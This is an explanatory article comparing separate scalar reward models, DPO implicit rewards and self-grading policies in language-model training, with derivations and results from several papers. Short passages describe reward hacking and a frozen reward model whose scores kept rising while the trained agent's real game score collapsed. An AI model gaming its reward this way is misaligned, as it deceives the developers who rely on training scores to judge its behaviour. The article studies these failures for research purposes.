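# Separate reward models as supervisors: cost, inspection, control and generalisation to unseen examples

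## What a separate reward model is and what it replaces

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on annotations, usually records of which of two answers a person preferred, and then use its scores to train the language model. The language model is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to receive more. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and became widely known through ChatGPT.

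A developer can use the policy itself as the scorer instead of a second model, either by prompting it to grade its own answers or by computing a score from the probabilities it assigns to them. Whether the scorer is separate or part of the policy affects the cost of training, how far people can inspect or change the scorer, and how reliable the scores are on answers unlike the annotated ones.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the later training of language models into three kinds: imitation of example answers, fine-tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable results. A developer does not need a reward model if a program can run the code or compare the final number with a known solution. Preference fine-tuning deals with qualities that are hard to specify, such as whether a reply has the right tone.

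A reward model replaces two older ways of scoring a model's attempts at such tasks during training. One is to have a person grade every attempt, which nobody can do at the required volume. The other is to use a formula such as ROUGE, which scores a summary by the words and phrases it shares with a summary that a person wrote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) compared ROUGE with the judgements of hired labellers and found about 57% agreement on summaries from ordinary fine-tuned models. On summaries from models trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level, while the paper's reward models still agreed with the labellers 62% of the time.

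### The training loop

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that labellers had written, which produced a reasonable starting policy.

A team of about 40 contractors then produced the preference labels by ranking between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. Two labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, so a second person would have reversed roughly one label in four.

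To turn these labels into a scorer, the team took the fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer that produces next-word probabilities, and trained the result to output a single number $r$ for a prompt and an answer. The training uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

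Suppose answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the predicted probability that a labeller picks A is about 69%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the labeller's actual choice. If the labeller picked A, the loss is 0.37. If the labeller picked B, the loss is 1.17, and the gradient on the two scores is more than twice as large.

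Lambert points out that only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 0.69, so a score of 1.2 means nothing on its own. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting all scores so that the labellers' own written answers averaged zero. The formula also implies that labellers almost never err when the gap between two answers' scores is large, but people still make mistakes in such cases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) corrects for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

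With the scorer in place, human labelling can stop for a while. The InstructGPT policy wrote answers to a set of 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers became more probable. The reward that PPO maximised was the score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the form that Stiennon and colleagues give:

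$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the current policy assigns to that answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability the starting model (the reference) assigns to it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm averaged over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

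In the example of answers A and B, suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy has made A 20 times more probable than it was at the start. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.3 and A's reward drops from 1.2 to 0.9. If B's probability hasn't changed, A keeps some advantage over B until the policy has made A about 3,000 times more probable than it was at the start. For an answer of 200 tokens (the word fragments in which language models write), that requires raising the probability of each token by only about 4%.

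According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where the scores are more trustworthy. A developer can also collect new comparisons of answers from the current policy, refit the reward model and repeat the process. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, though most of their comparisons used answers from the earlier, supervised models.

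A well-known failure of this loop is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its training score without doing the intended task better. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as exploiting loopholes in the process that determines the reward. The loophole can be in a learned reward model or, as *CARE* (2026) explains, in written criteria that are badly worded or incomplete.

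### Where the score can come from

Nothing in the penalised reward requires $r$ to come from a network with a single numerical output. Current methods draw on four sources.

The InstructGPT scorer is a scalar reward model, a language model's body with a linear layer on top that outputs a single number with no explanation. It has its own training data and weights, and it may differ in size from the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a scorer with 6 billion parameters for policies of up to 175 billion.

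A separate language model can instead write out its verdict. It is called a generative reward model if developers have trained it to grade, and a prompted judge if they only give it instructions. The instructions often include a rubric, a list of written criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a generative reward model that is trained before any of its scores are used to train the policy. Several stronger models grade sample answers on each criterion, and the reward model is rewarded for matching the median grade in a fixed output format. This process doesn't require people to label pairs, so "annotations" in current practice may mean grades from other language models.

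The policy's own probabilities are a third source of scores. *InstructionCP* (2024), in its review of earlier methods, describes how Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fits the policy directly to preference pairs through a loss built on the Bradley-Terry model. DPO uses no separate scorer. After training, the quantity $\beta \log (\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which was the penalty above, serves as an implicit reward. An answer scores well if the policy gives it much more probability than the reference model does. How well these scores rank unfamiliar answers has to be tested empirically.

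Finally, developers can prompt the policy, or a copy of it, to grade what it has written. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) describes SCORE, a system in which one set of weights both writes research reports and evaluates them, on the ground that the two tasks draw on overlapping abilities. Each role has its own reward, but both rewards update the same weights, so training the grader also changes the writer. Here too, experiments are needed to show whether a policy grades itself fairly.

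| Source of the score | Own weights? | Own training data? | Written reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Yes | Yes, usually preference pairs | No |
| Separate generative reward model | Yes | Yes, preference labels or graded answers | Yes, in most designs |
| Separate prompted judge | Yes | None for the task | Yes, if the prompt asks for one |
| Policy's own probabilities | No, only a stored reference model | No, the pairs train the policy itself | No |
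| Policy prompted to grade itself | No, or a copy of the policy's | Usually none | Yes, if the prompt asks for one |

A reward model can have separate weights from the policy without being independent of it. InstructGPT's reward model and policy both started from models that had learned from the same demonstrations, and a blind spot from that stage could survive in both. A judge model from another developer, prompted rather than trained for the task, may be more independent of the policy than a custom reward model.

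### The original argument for separation

The case for a separate reward model predates chatbots. Christiano and colleagues worked on Atari games and simulated robots, where a policy may need thousands of hours of play and having a person watch all of it would be impractical. They ran three processes at once: the policy acted and learned from predicted rewards, a person compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and the reward model was repeatedly refitted to the comparisons so far. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions, which the researchers estimated reduced human involvement by a factor of roughly 1,000. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward across the robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, it also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for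 which nobody had an obvious way to write down a reward.

Leike and colleagues presented the separate reward model as a safety measure rather than a way to save resources. They proposed learning what to achieve separately from how to achieve it. If the objective sits in its own model, a developer can test that model against people's judgements without running the policy, and can decide separately whether to trust each part. They illustrate the test with nine Atari games, comparing learned rewards with the real game score. The two correlated well in games such as Beamrider and Q\*bert and badly in others, including Breakout and Private Eye. If the objective had been part of the policy, a bad result in Breakout could have come from either a wrong goal or a lack of skill.

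Of the advantages usually credited to separating the reward model from the policy, being able to test the reward model is the best supported. Claims about replacement need more qualification. Leike and colleagues claim that developers can plug a more capable policy into the same setup. Developers can also, in principle, replace the reward model and keep the policy, because the policy needs only a number from it, but a policy already trained on the old scores still has their effects in its weights.

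Early evidence counts against reusing a trained reward model on a new policy. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The reward model's scores for the agent kept rising while the agent's actual game score collapsed. Christiano and colleagues had seen a similar problem when they gathered comparisons only at the start of training. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which produced endless volleys. Reusing a reward model on a new policy therefore probably requires fresh labels on what that policy does.

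The argument also depends on an assumption that Leike and colleagues state explicitly, that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They concede exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can take as much work as finding it. They infer from this assumption that a reward model should be easier to interpret and debug than a policy. This inference looks weaker for language models than it did for Atari. Grading an essay may well take less effort than writing one, but a reward model for essays is itself a language model with billions of parameters, and the relative ease of grading doesn't make those parameters easier to interpret.

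### Three meanings of "white-box"

People who favour separate reward models sometimes call them white-box, in contrast to a policy whose judgement is mixed in with everything else it does. "White-box" covers three properties, and a model can have one without the others.

One sense of white-box access is open weights, meaning that someone can read and alter the model's weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input). This access depends on having the files and permission to use them. OpenAI has it for the reward models it trains, but *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), published on OpenAI's own research blog, still calls them black boxes because developers "often don't deeply understand what the RM is actually rewarding".

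Another is legible reasons, meaning that the scorer explains its verdict in a way a person can follow. Generative reward models and judges can do this even when their weights are secret, but the explanation may have little to do with the verdict. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, training rewards the grades and the extracted values, which a program can check, and leaves the free-form reasoning unsupervised, so that stage does not directly penalise a spurious explanation for a correct grade.

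The last property is editable criteria, meaning that a person can change what the scorer rewards by changing a text. A judge with a rubric in its prompt has this property, and Sodhi and colleagues describe such rubrics as "interpretable and steerable by construction". A judge can give legible reasons without having editable criteria. The judge in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) receives an instruction and two responses and must propose its own rubric before it decides, so a developer can read the criteria in each case but did not set them.

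A rubric that is clear and editable may still miss much of what people care about. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected criteria from about 1,000 people in 19 countries for prompts on contested subjects, then scored new answers by how well they met those criteria. Individual raters preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement with the crowd's combined ranking was higher, at about 75%, which suggests that part of the shortfall comes from people disagreeing with one another. It also remains unclear, according to Sodhi and colleagues, how reliably removing an unwanted criterion from a rubric improves the behaviour of the model trained on it.

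## Reading the reward from the policy's own probabilities

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) defines an implicit reward, $\beta \log (\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which can in theory express any preferences that a scalar reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss can. In practice the two rank unfamiliar answers differently, and researchers disagree about why.

### Deriving the implicit reward

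Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the penalised reward that PPO maximises in RLHF. For a prompt $x$, the goal is the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}$ means the average over answers that the policy writes. The solution has a closed form:

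$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy, $\pi^*$, multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results to add up to one. We can check that this is the maximum by writing the objective in terms of $\pi^*$, which gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy $\pi$. The KL divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so no other policy does better.

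Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. DPO avoids the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. The term therefore cancels. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

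$$-\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

This is the usual reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of the scalar score, and minimising it trains the policy directly.

As an example, suppose that a prompt has only three possible answers and that $\beta$ is 0.5.

| Answer | Reward | Starting probability | Best policy's probability | Implicit reward |
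|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.519 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.376 | −0.38 |

$Z$ is about 2.12 and $\beta \log Z$ is about 0.38, so each implicit reward is 0.38 lower than the original reward. The gap between A and B is still 0.8, so the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is still 69%. The best policy writes C more often than B, but C has the lower implicit reward because its probability fell from 0.80 to 0.376. The implicit reward measures the change in an answer's probability, so a common answer can score lower than a rare one.

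The gradient of the DPO loss raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. It weights each pair by how wrong the policy's current ranking is. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and each pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight moves towards zero once the policy ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, and towards one if it ranks the pair badly wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

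The DPO paper also proves that, under mild assumptions, every reward function compatible with the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent in the implicit form. Two reward functions are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and equivalent functions imply the same preferences and the same best policy. A separate scorer then looks redundant, since DPO produces both a trained policy and a scorer from the same pairs. In experiments on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO with a separate reward model.

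The proof concerns which preferences the formula can represent. Many reward functions fit a finite set of training pairs, and the proof doesn't determine which one training will produce. Two of these functions can agree on every training pair and still disagree about a new answer.

### Accuracy away from the training data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic comparison of scalar reward models and DPO policies in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both on the same preference pairs, starting from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, and measured how often each gave the preferred answer the higher score. In the main experiments they trained on one of three datasets, then tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others.

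On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the scalar and implicit scorers were about even, with the scalar scorer ahead in 52% of runs. On the other datasets, the scalar scorer won more than 90% of the time, even when the implicit scorer had done better on the held-out pairs.

Two further settings, both using Gemma-2B, each tested one kind of distribution shift. In one, the scorers were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and then scored summaries of news articles. In the other, the prompts came from the same source as in training, but versions of Llama-3-8B wrote the answers. The implicit scorer was less accurate in both. Lin and colleagues report that its accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most across all five shifted settings.

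A difference of that size can still affect the policy. The researchers started with a Gemma-2B policy already trained with DPO, used each scorer to label fresh answers, and ran two more rounds of DPO on the new labels. They tested the results on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares a policy's answers with GPT-4's. The policy's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, rose from 10.09% to 13.86% with the scalar reward model's labels and to 11.13% with the implicit reward's labels.

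### How a training step reaches unseen answers

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of the gap by deriving how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of an unseen answer.

A language model converts a text into a hidden representation $h$, a list of numbers that encodes the text so far. Its last layer, the unembedding matrix, converts $h$ into a raw score for each possible next token. A scalar reward model replaces that matrix with a single vector $u$ and computes the reward $r(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$, the inner product of $u$ with the representation of the prompt $x$ and the whole answer $y$. To keep the analysis tractable, Razin and colleagues assume that the hidden representations stay fixed, so training changes only $u$ in the scalar reward model and only the unembedding matrix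 in the language model.

For the scalar reward model, a training step on the pair $(y^+, y^-)$ changes the score of an unseen answer $\bar{y}$ to a prompt $\bar{x}$ by

$$\Delta r(\bar{x}, \bar{y}) = \eta\, g \,\langle h_{\bar{x},\bar{y}},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-} \rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive number that is larger when the scorer ranks the pair wrongly. The score rises if the new answer's representation aligns better with the preferred answer than with the rejected one. The tokens of the answers matter only through these representations. Language models tend to give similar representations to texts with similar meanings, so a step that rewards "yes" should also raise the score of "certainly".

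The formula for the implicit reward is a sum over pairs of token positions, one in the new answer and one in the training answer. Each term is again an inner product of hidden representations, but multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the two tokens. The coefficient is positive if the tokens are identical. If they differ, it can be negative, most likely when each token would have been plausible in the other's place. Synonyms are often interchangeable in this way, so a training step that rewards one wording can lower the score of another with the same meaning.

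In a simple case with one-word answers, a policy asked whether it agrees with a statement might answer "yes" with probability 0.5, "sure" with 0.3, "no" with 0.1 and "never" with 0.1. One step of training it to prefer "yes" to "no" raises the raw score of "yes" by 0.1 and lowers that of "no" by 0.1. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, the log-probability of "yes" rises by about 0.06 and that of "no" falls by about 0.14. The log-probabilities of "sure" and "never" each fall by about 0.04, so the gap between them is unchanged, although "sure" means agreement and "never" means refusal.

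Theorem 2 of the paper generalises this example. It assumes fixed hidden representations, one-token training answers, a small enough learning rate, and training pairs that both kinds of scorer can fit perfectly. The test pairs are single tokens that never appeared as answers in training. Under these conditions, gradient descent brings both scorers to perfect accuracy on the training pairs, but the implicit scorer's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 0.5 throughout training.

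The theorem's guarantee for the scalar reward model depends on the hidden representations. One direction in these representations separates preferred from rejected training answers by the widest margin. After enough training, the scalar reward model correctly ranks at least every test pair that this direction ranks correctly. If the representations don't reflect the relevant difference in meaning, the guarantee may be worth little.

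Real training changes all the weights and uses long answers, so Razin and colleagues also ran experiments that restricted neither the weights nor the answer length. One used prompts from the Persona dataset, which ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four preferred answers that express agreement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four rejected ones, such as "My judgement: no". They trained both kinds of scorer from four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, then tested them on reworded answers, such as "My response would be certainly" against "I lean toward nope".

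Both types of scorer ranked the original answers perfectly. On the reworded answers, the scalar reward models had an accuracy of 1.00 and the implicit scorers about 0.02. A scorer that had learned nothing relevant would get about half the pairs right, so the implicit scorers were systematically giving disagreement the higher score.

The negative coefficients for interchangeable words can explain an inversion like this, but the choice of wording may have made it more extreme. The reworded agreeing answers begin with "My", which opened only rejected answers in training. The failure still comes from surface wording, but 0.02 is probably not typical of paraphrases.

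### Rewording and changes of subject

The same paper reports experiments on more realistic data with six instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The researchers trained each kind of scorer on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and separately on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of mathematical solutions. For the chat data, they also had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test answers or translate them into French and Spanish, which changes the tokens but mostly preserves the meaning.

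| Trained on | Tested on | Scalar reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out chat pairs | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback | Chat pairs, paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out maths pairs | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardMATH | Maths pairs from another benchmark | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

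The figures are accuracies averaged over the six models. Scalar reward models did better on rewording, as the theory predicts. The largest difference was on maths pairs from another benchmark, where the scalar models were almost always right and the implicit scorers were close to chance.

When the test subject differed from the training subject, the implicit reward did as well as the scalar reward model or better on average. After chat training, its lead came from the maths subset (0.737 accuracy against 0.513) and the code subset (0.830 against 0.754) of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The two scorers tied on RewardMATH. After maths training they nearly tied on average, but this result is less informative because both did slightly worse than chance on every version of the chat data. The implicit reward still led on code, with 0.740 against 0.604.

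Lin and colleagues left code and reasoning for future work, so their results don't conflict with this one. This result does rule out the claim that implicit rewards always generalise worse. Razin and colleagues have no explanation for the implicit reward's advantage on new subjects, and suggest investigating whether it consistently does better in some cases.

The two papers do differ on held-out pairs from the training dataset. Lin and colleagues found that the scorers performed equally well there, while the table shows a gap of about 11 percentage points for chat. Razin and colleagues attribute their gap to a mild form of rewording, since the held-out answers resemble the training answers in meaning but not in wording. Their training may also have contributed. They made five passes over a small dataset, and training accuracy exceeded 99%, whereas Lin and colleagues trained their DPO models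 for two passes.

The researchers ruled out two simpler causes. The first is that the implicit reward adds up contributions from every token, whereas a scalar reward model normally reads only the final hidden representation. To test this, they trained a scalar model on the average of all the answer's representations. The second is the implicit reward's use of a reference model, which they removed in a separate test. Neither change altered the pattern with Llama-3.1-8B.

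They also tested a simple generative reward model, which reads the prompt and answer and uses the probability of the word "Yes" as its score. It handled rewording much better than the implicit reward, with an accuracy of 0.918 on the maths pairs, compared with 0.515. A language model's output probabilities can therefore give a robust score. The implicit reward is weak because it uses the probability of the answer itself, which depends on how the answer is phrased.

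None of these comparisons between scalar and implicit scorers used a model with more than 8 billion parameters. Larger models may represent paraphrases more similarly, but the implicit reward's update would still have token-dependent coefficients.

### Is the implicit reward harder to learn?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, had earlier offered a different explanation. They assumed, as Leike and colleagues did, that checking is often easier than producing. They asked why the two-stage method, training a reward model and then a policy, usually works better than training the policy directly on the preference pairs. The two-stage method can't add any information about human preferences beyond what the pairs contain. They prove that the two methods reach the same result if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions and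 optimisation is exact.

To confirm this, they trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used the DPO loss for both methods, so that the optimiser could not explain the difference. The direct method trained on the original preference pairs. For the two-stage method, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, a separate reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. GPT-4o judged the final summaries. The two-stage method won by 10 to 12 percentage points across different amounts of preference data, and it also improved a policy already trained with DPO on the same pairs.

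Swamy and colleagues think the gain arises because the reward function is relatively simple. If a simple rule separates good summaries from bad ones, a reward model can learn it from limited data. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas direct training has to search the much larger set of all possible policies.

In a maze, for example, someone can learn to recognise a successful route from a few examples that reach the exit without passing through a wall. To learn a policy from examples alone, they would need to see the right direction at every junction.

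The same argument applies to the implicit reward as a scorer. A policy's log-probabilities give each token a value as it is written, and that value, which reinforcement learning calls a Q-function, has to reflect how good the possible continuations are. Converting between a Q-function and a policy takes only a logarithm or an exponential, so on this view learning an implicit reward is as hard as learning to write good answers. In line with this, the researchers found that scalar reward models predicted held-out preferences better than implicit ones. They also found that separate reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good as large ones at picking the best of several summaries.

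They tested the explanation on two tasks designed to make checking about as hard as writing. In one, the summaries were only two words long. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary, so a perfect checker would need to know that summary and could copy it. The two-stage method's advantage shrank to about 1 percentage point in the first task and disappeared in the second.

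Razin and colleagues reject this explanation for the difference in scoring accuracy. They prove that an implicit reward can separate every correct answer from every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 148. If the starting model produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained model could still produce one at most once in about seven billion. It would score answers perfectly but be useless for writing them, because the implicit reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed rather than on how high it is.

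Their experiment uses Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. The researchers trained both kinds of scorer from Pythia-1B on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit scorer had an accuracy of 0.993, compared with 0.980 for the scalar reward model. When asked to write a route for each training and test network, the model used as the implicit scorer produced no valid cycles.

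Training could have considerably raised the chance of generating a valid route even though none of the sampled routes was valid. A random ordering of ten points traces a particular cycle only about once in 180,000 attempts, and the researchers sampled 1,200 routes, one per network. The experiment still shows that a scorer can be accurate without being able to generate correct answers at any useful rate, which contradicts the claim that an implicit reward must learn to generate before it can verify.

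Much of Swamy and colleagues' argument still holds, because it is mainly about the quality of trained policies. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generation may explain why DPO policies are often worse than policies trained against a separate reward model. They reject it only as the reason implicit rewards rank answers less accurately, and they suggest that reliance on surface wording could also harm DPO policies.

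The evidence from the two special tasks is mixed. The ROUGE-L result fits both accounts, because sensitivity to exact words does no harm when the reward is based on matching words. The two-word result fits Swamy and colleagues' account better. The problem that Razin and colleagues identify already arises with one-token answers, so it doesn't obviously explain why the gap would close. Both causes could contribute.

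### Using the implicit reward to label new data

The best case for implicit rewards comes from having the policy score only its own answers. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes DICE, a method that starts from a policy already trained with DPO. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards become a new preference pair. Another round of DPO then trains the policy on these pairs. The method needs no new human labels and no separate reward model.

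After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 had risen from 12.69% to 20.71% for a policy based on Mistral-7B and from 18.20% to 27.55% for one based on Llama-3-8B. Prompting the same policies to grade their own answers from 0 to 5 produced smaller gains, to 14.14% for Mistral and 21.80% for Llama. More DPO on the original pairs raised the Llama policy to about 21% but reduced the Mistral policy to about 5%. The researchers chose $\beta$ for each method by its AlpacaEval 2 results, so the absolute gains may be somewhat inflated.

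The gains depend heavily on two corrections to the raw implicit reward. The first is a length penalty. Without it, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. DICE sets the penalty automatically so that this difference is close to zero. The second is replay, which mixes the new pairs with pairs from the original preference data.

Without replay or the length penalty, one round of DICE raised the Mistral policy's win rate only from 12.69% to 13.32%. Replay alone raised it to 15.92%, the length penalty alone to 18.88%, and both together to 19.03%. The gain without either correction is close to the one-point improvement Lin and colleagues saw when they used implicit rewards to label new answers, so the two papers conflict less than their main results suggest.

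Chen and colleagues also compared the implicit reward with a scalar reward model trained from the same starting model on the same 60,000 pairs. On 500 pairs of answers from the policy, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's preference 69.8% of the time and the scalar model 62.4%. Another scalar model, trained on 555,000 pairs, agreed with GPT-4o 65.6% of the time.

Lin and colleagues found the reverse, but this test appears to favour the implicit reward. The 500 pairs came from DICE's dataset, which pairs the answers that the length-corrected implicit reward ranked highest and lowest out of 16. A scorer is more likely to be right about answers whose scores it separates widely, and the pairs were not selected for similarly wide gaps in the scalar models' scores. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to a policy's own answers and say that scalar reward models do better across a wider range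 of tasks when preference data is plentiful.

Chen and colleagues saw no continuous improvement from relabelling beyond three rounds. They also warn that a badly trained implicit reward can make the procedure collapse, as a bad reward model can in ordinary RLHF.

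## Letting the policy grade its own answers

A policy can also grade its own answers in words, usually with a short justification before the score. This carries two risks, because the judge shares the policy's weights and, in most designs, has no reference answer (a known correct answer) to compare with. Recent experiments make it possible to partly separate these risks.

### The self-rewarding loop

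In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) object to the usual practice of freezing the reward model. A frozen reward model can't get better while the policy trains, so its quality limits how far the policy can improve. If the policy also grades its own answers, training that improves the answers may also improve the grading, which gives the next round better labels.

They started from Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. To make the grading examples, they had a model write justifications and scores for answers that people had already ranked, and kept the evaluations whose scores agreed with the human order. Each round of the loop then had four steps:

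1. A fixed model wrote new prompts in the style of the human ones.
2. The current policy wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same policy graded each answer three times on a five-point scale, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The researchers averaged the three grades.
4. The best and worst answers formed a preference pair, unless they tied, and DPO trained the policy on these pairs.

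The new policy then wrote and graded the answers for the next round, so the judge changed between rounds but not within one.

| Policy | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings when judging |
|---|---|---|
| Before any self-judged training | 9.94% | 78.7% |
| After one round | 15.38% | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 20.44% | 81.7% |

Both columns improve, consistent with the argument. However, the AlpacaEval 2 win rates are not corrected for length, and the answers more than doubled in length over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the win rates. In a small blind comparison on 50 prompts, they also preferred the later policies' answers by growing margins.

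Two rounds of self-judged training raised the judge's agreement with people by only 3 points, whereas the grading examples had earlier raised it from 65.1% to 78.7%. Most of the judge's skill therefore came from human rankings. The main experiments never keep the judge at its first version, so we can't tell from them how much of the policy's gain depends on the judge improving. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeated rounds of DPO beat a single round even though a fixed external reward model labelled each one.

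Their objection also applies to freezing rather than to separation. Christiano and colleagues kept a separate reward model and refitted it throughout training.

The loop did little to improve mathematics and logical reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that self-rewarding works poorly in mathematics. Its method has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers.

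### Why the gains run out

Progress tends to stop after a few rounds. When Chen and colleagues ran the prompted-judge baseline from their DICE experiments for a third round, the Llama policy's length-controlled win rate fell from 21.80% to 16.86%, and the Mistral policy's from 14.14% to 13.95%. They think reusing the same prompts in every round may have contributed.

In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found another cause. As a policy improves, its worst answers improve along with its best, so DPO has less of a difference to learn from. In their runs with Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores for preferred and rejected answers shrank ninefold over four rounds. They also prove that the DPO gradient goes to zero as the hidden representations of the two answers converge.

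To fix this, they use answers from other versions of the policy as well. They take the rejected answer from the starting model if that model produced the lowest-scoring one. For the preferred answer, they train a temporary model one step further and use its best answer if it outscores the current policy's. On AlpacaEval 2, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate to 29.44%, compared with 19.69% for ordinary self-rewarding with about the same computation.

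The current policy still did all the grading, so the gain came from choosing better pairs rather than from a better judge. A separate judge would probably have the same problem, because it would also be choosing among increasingly similar answers from one policy.

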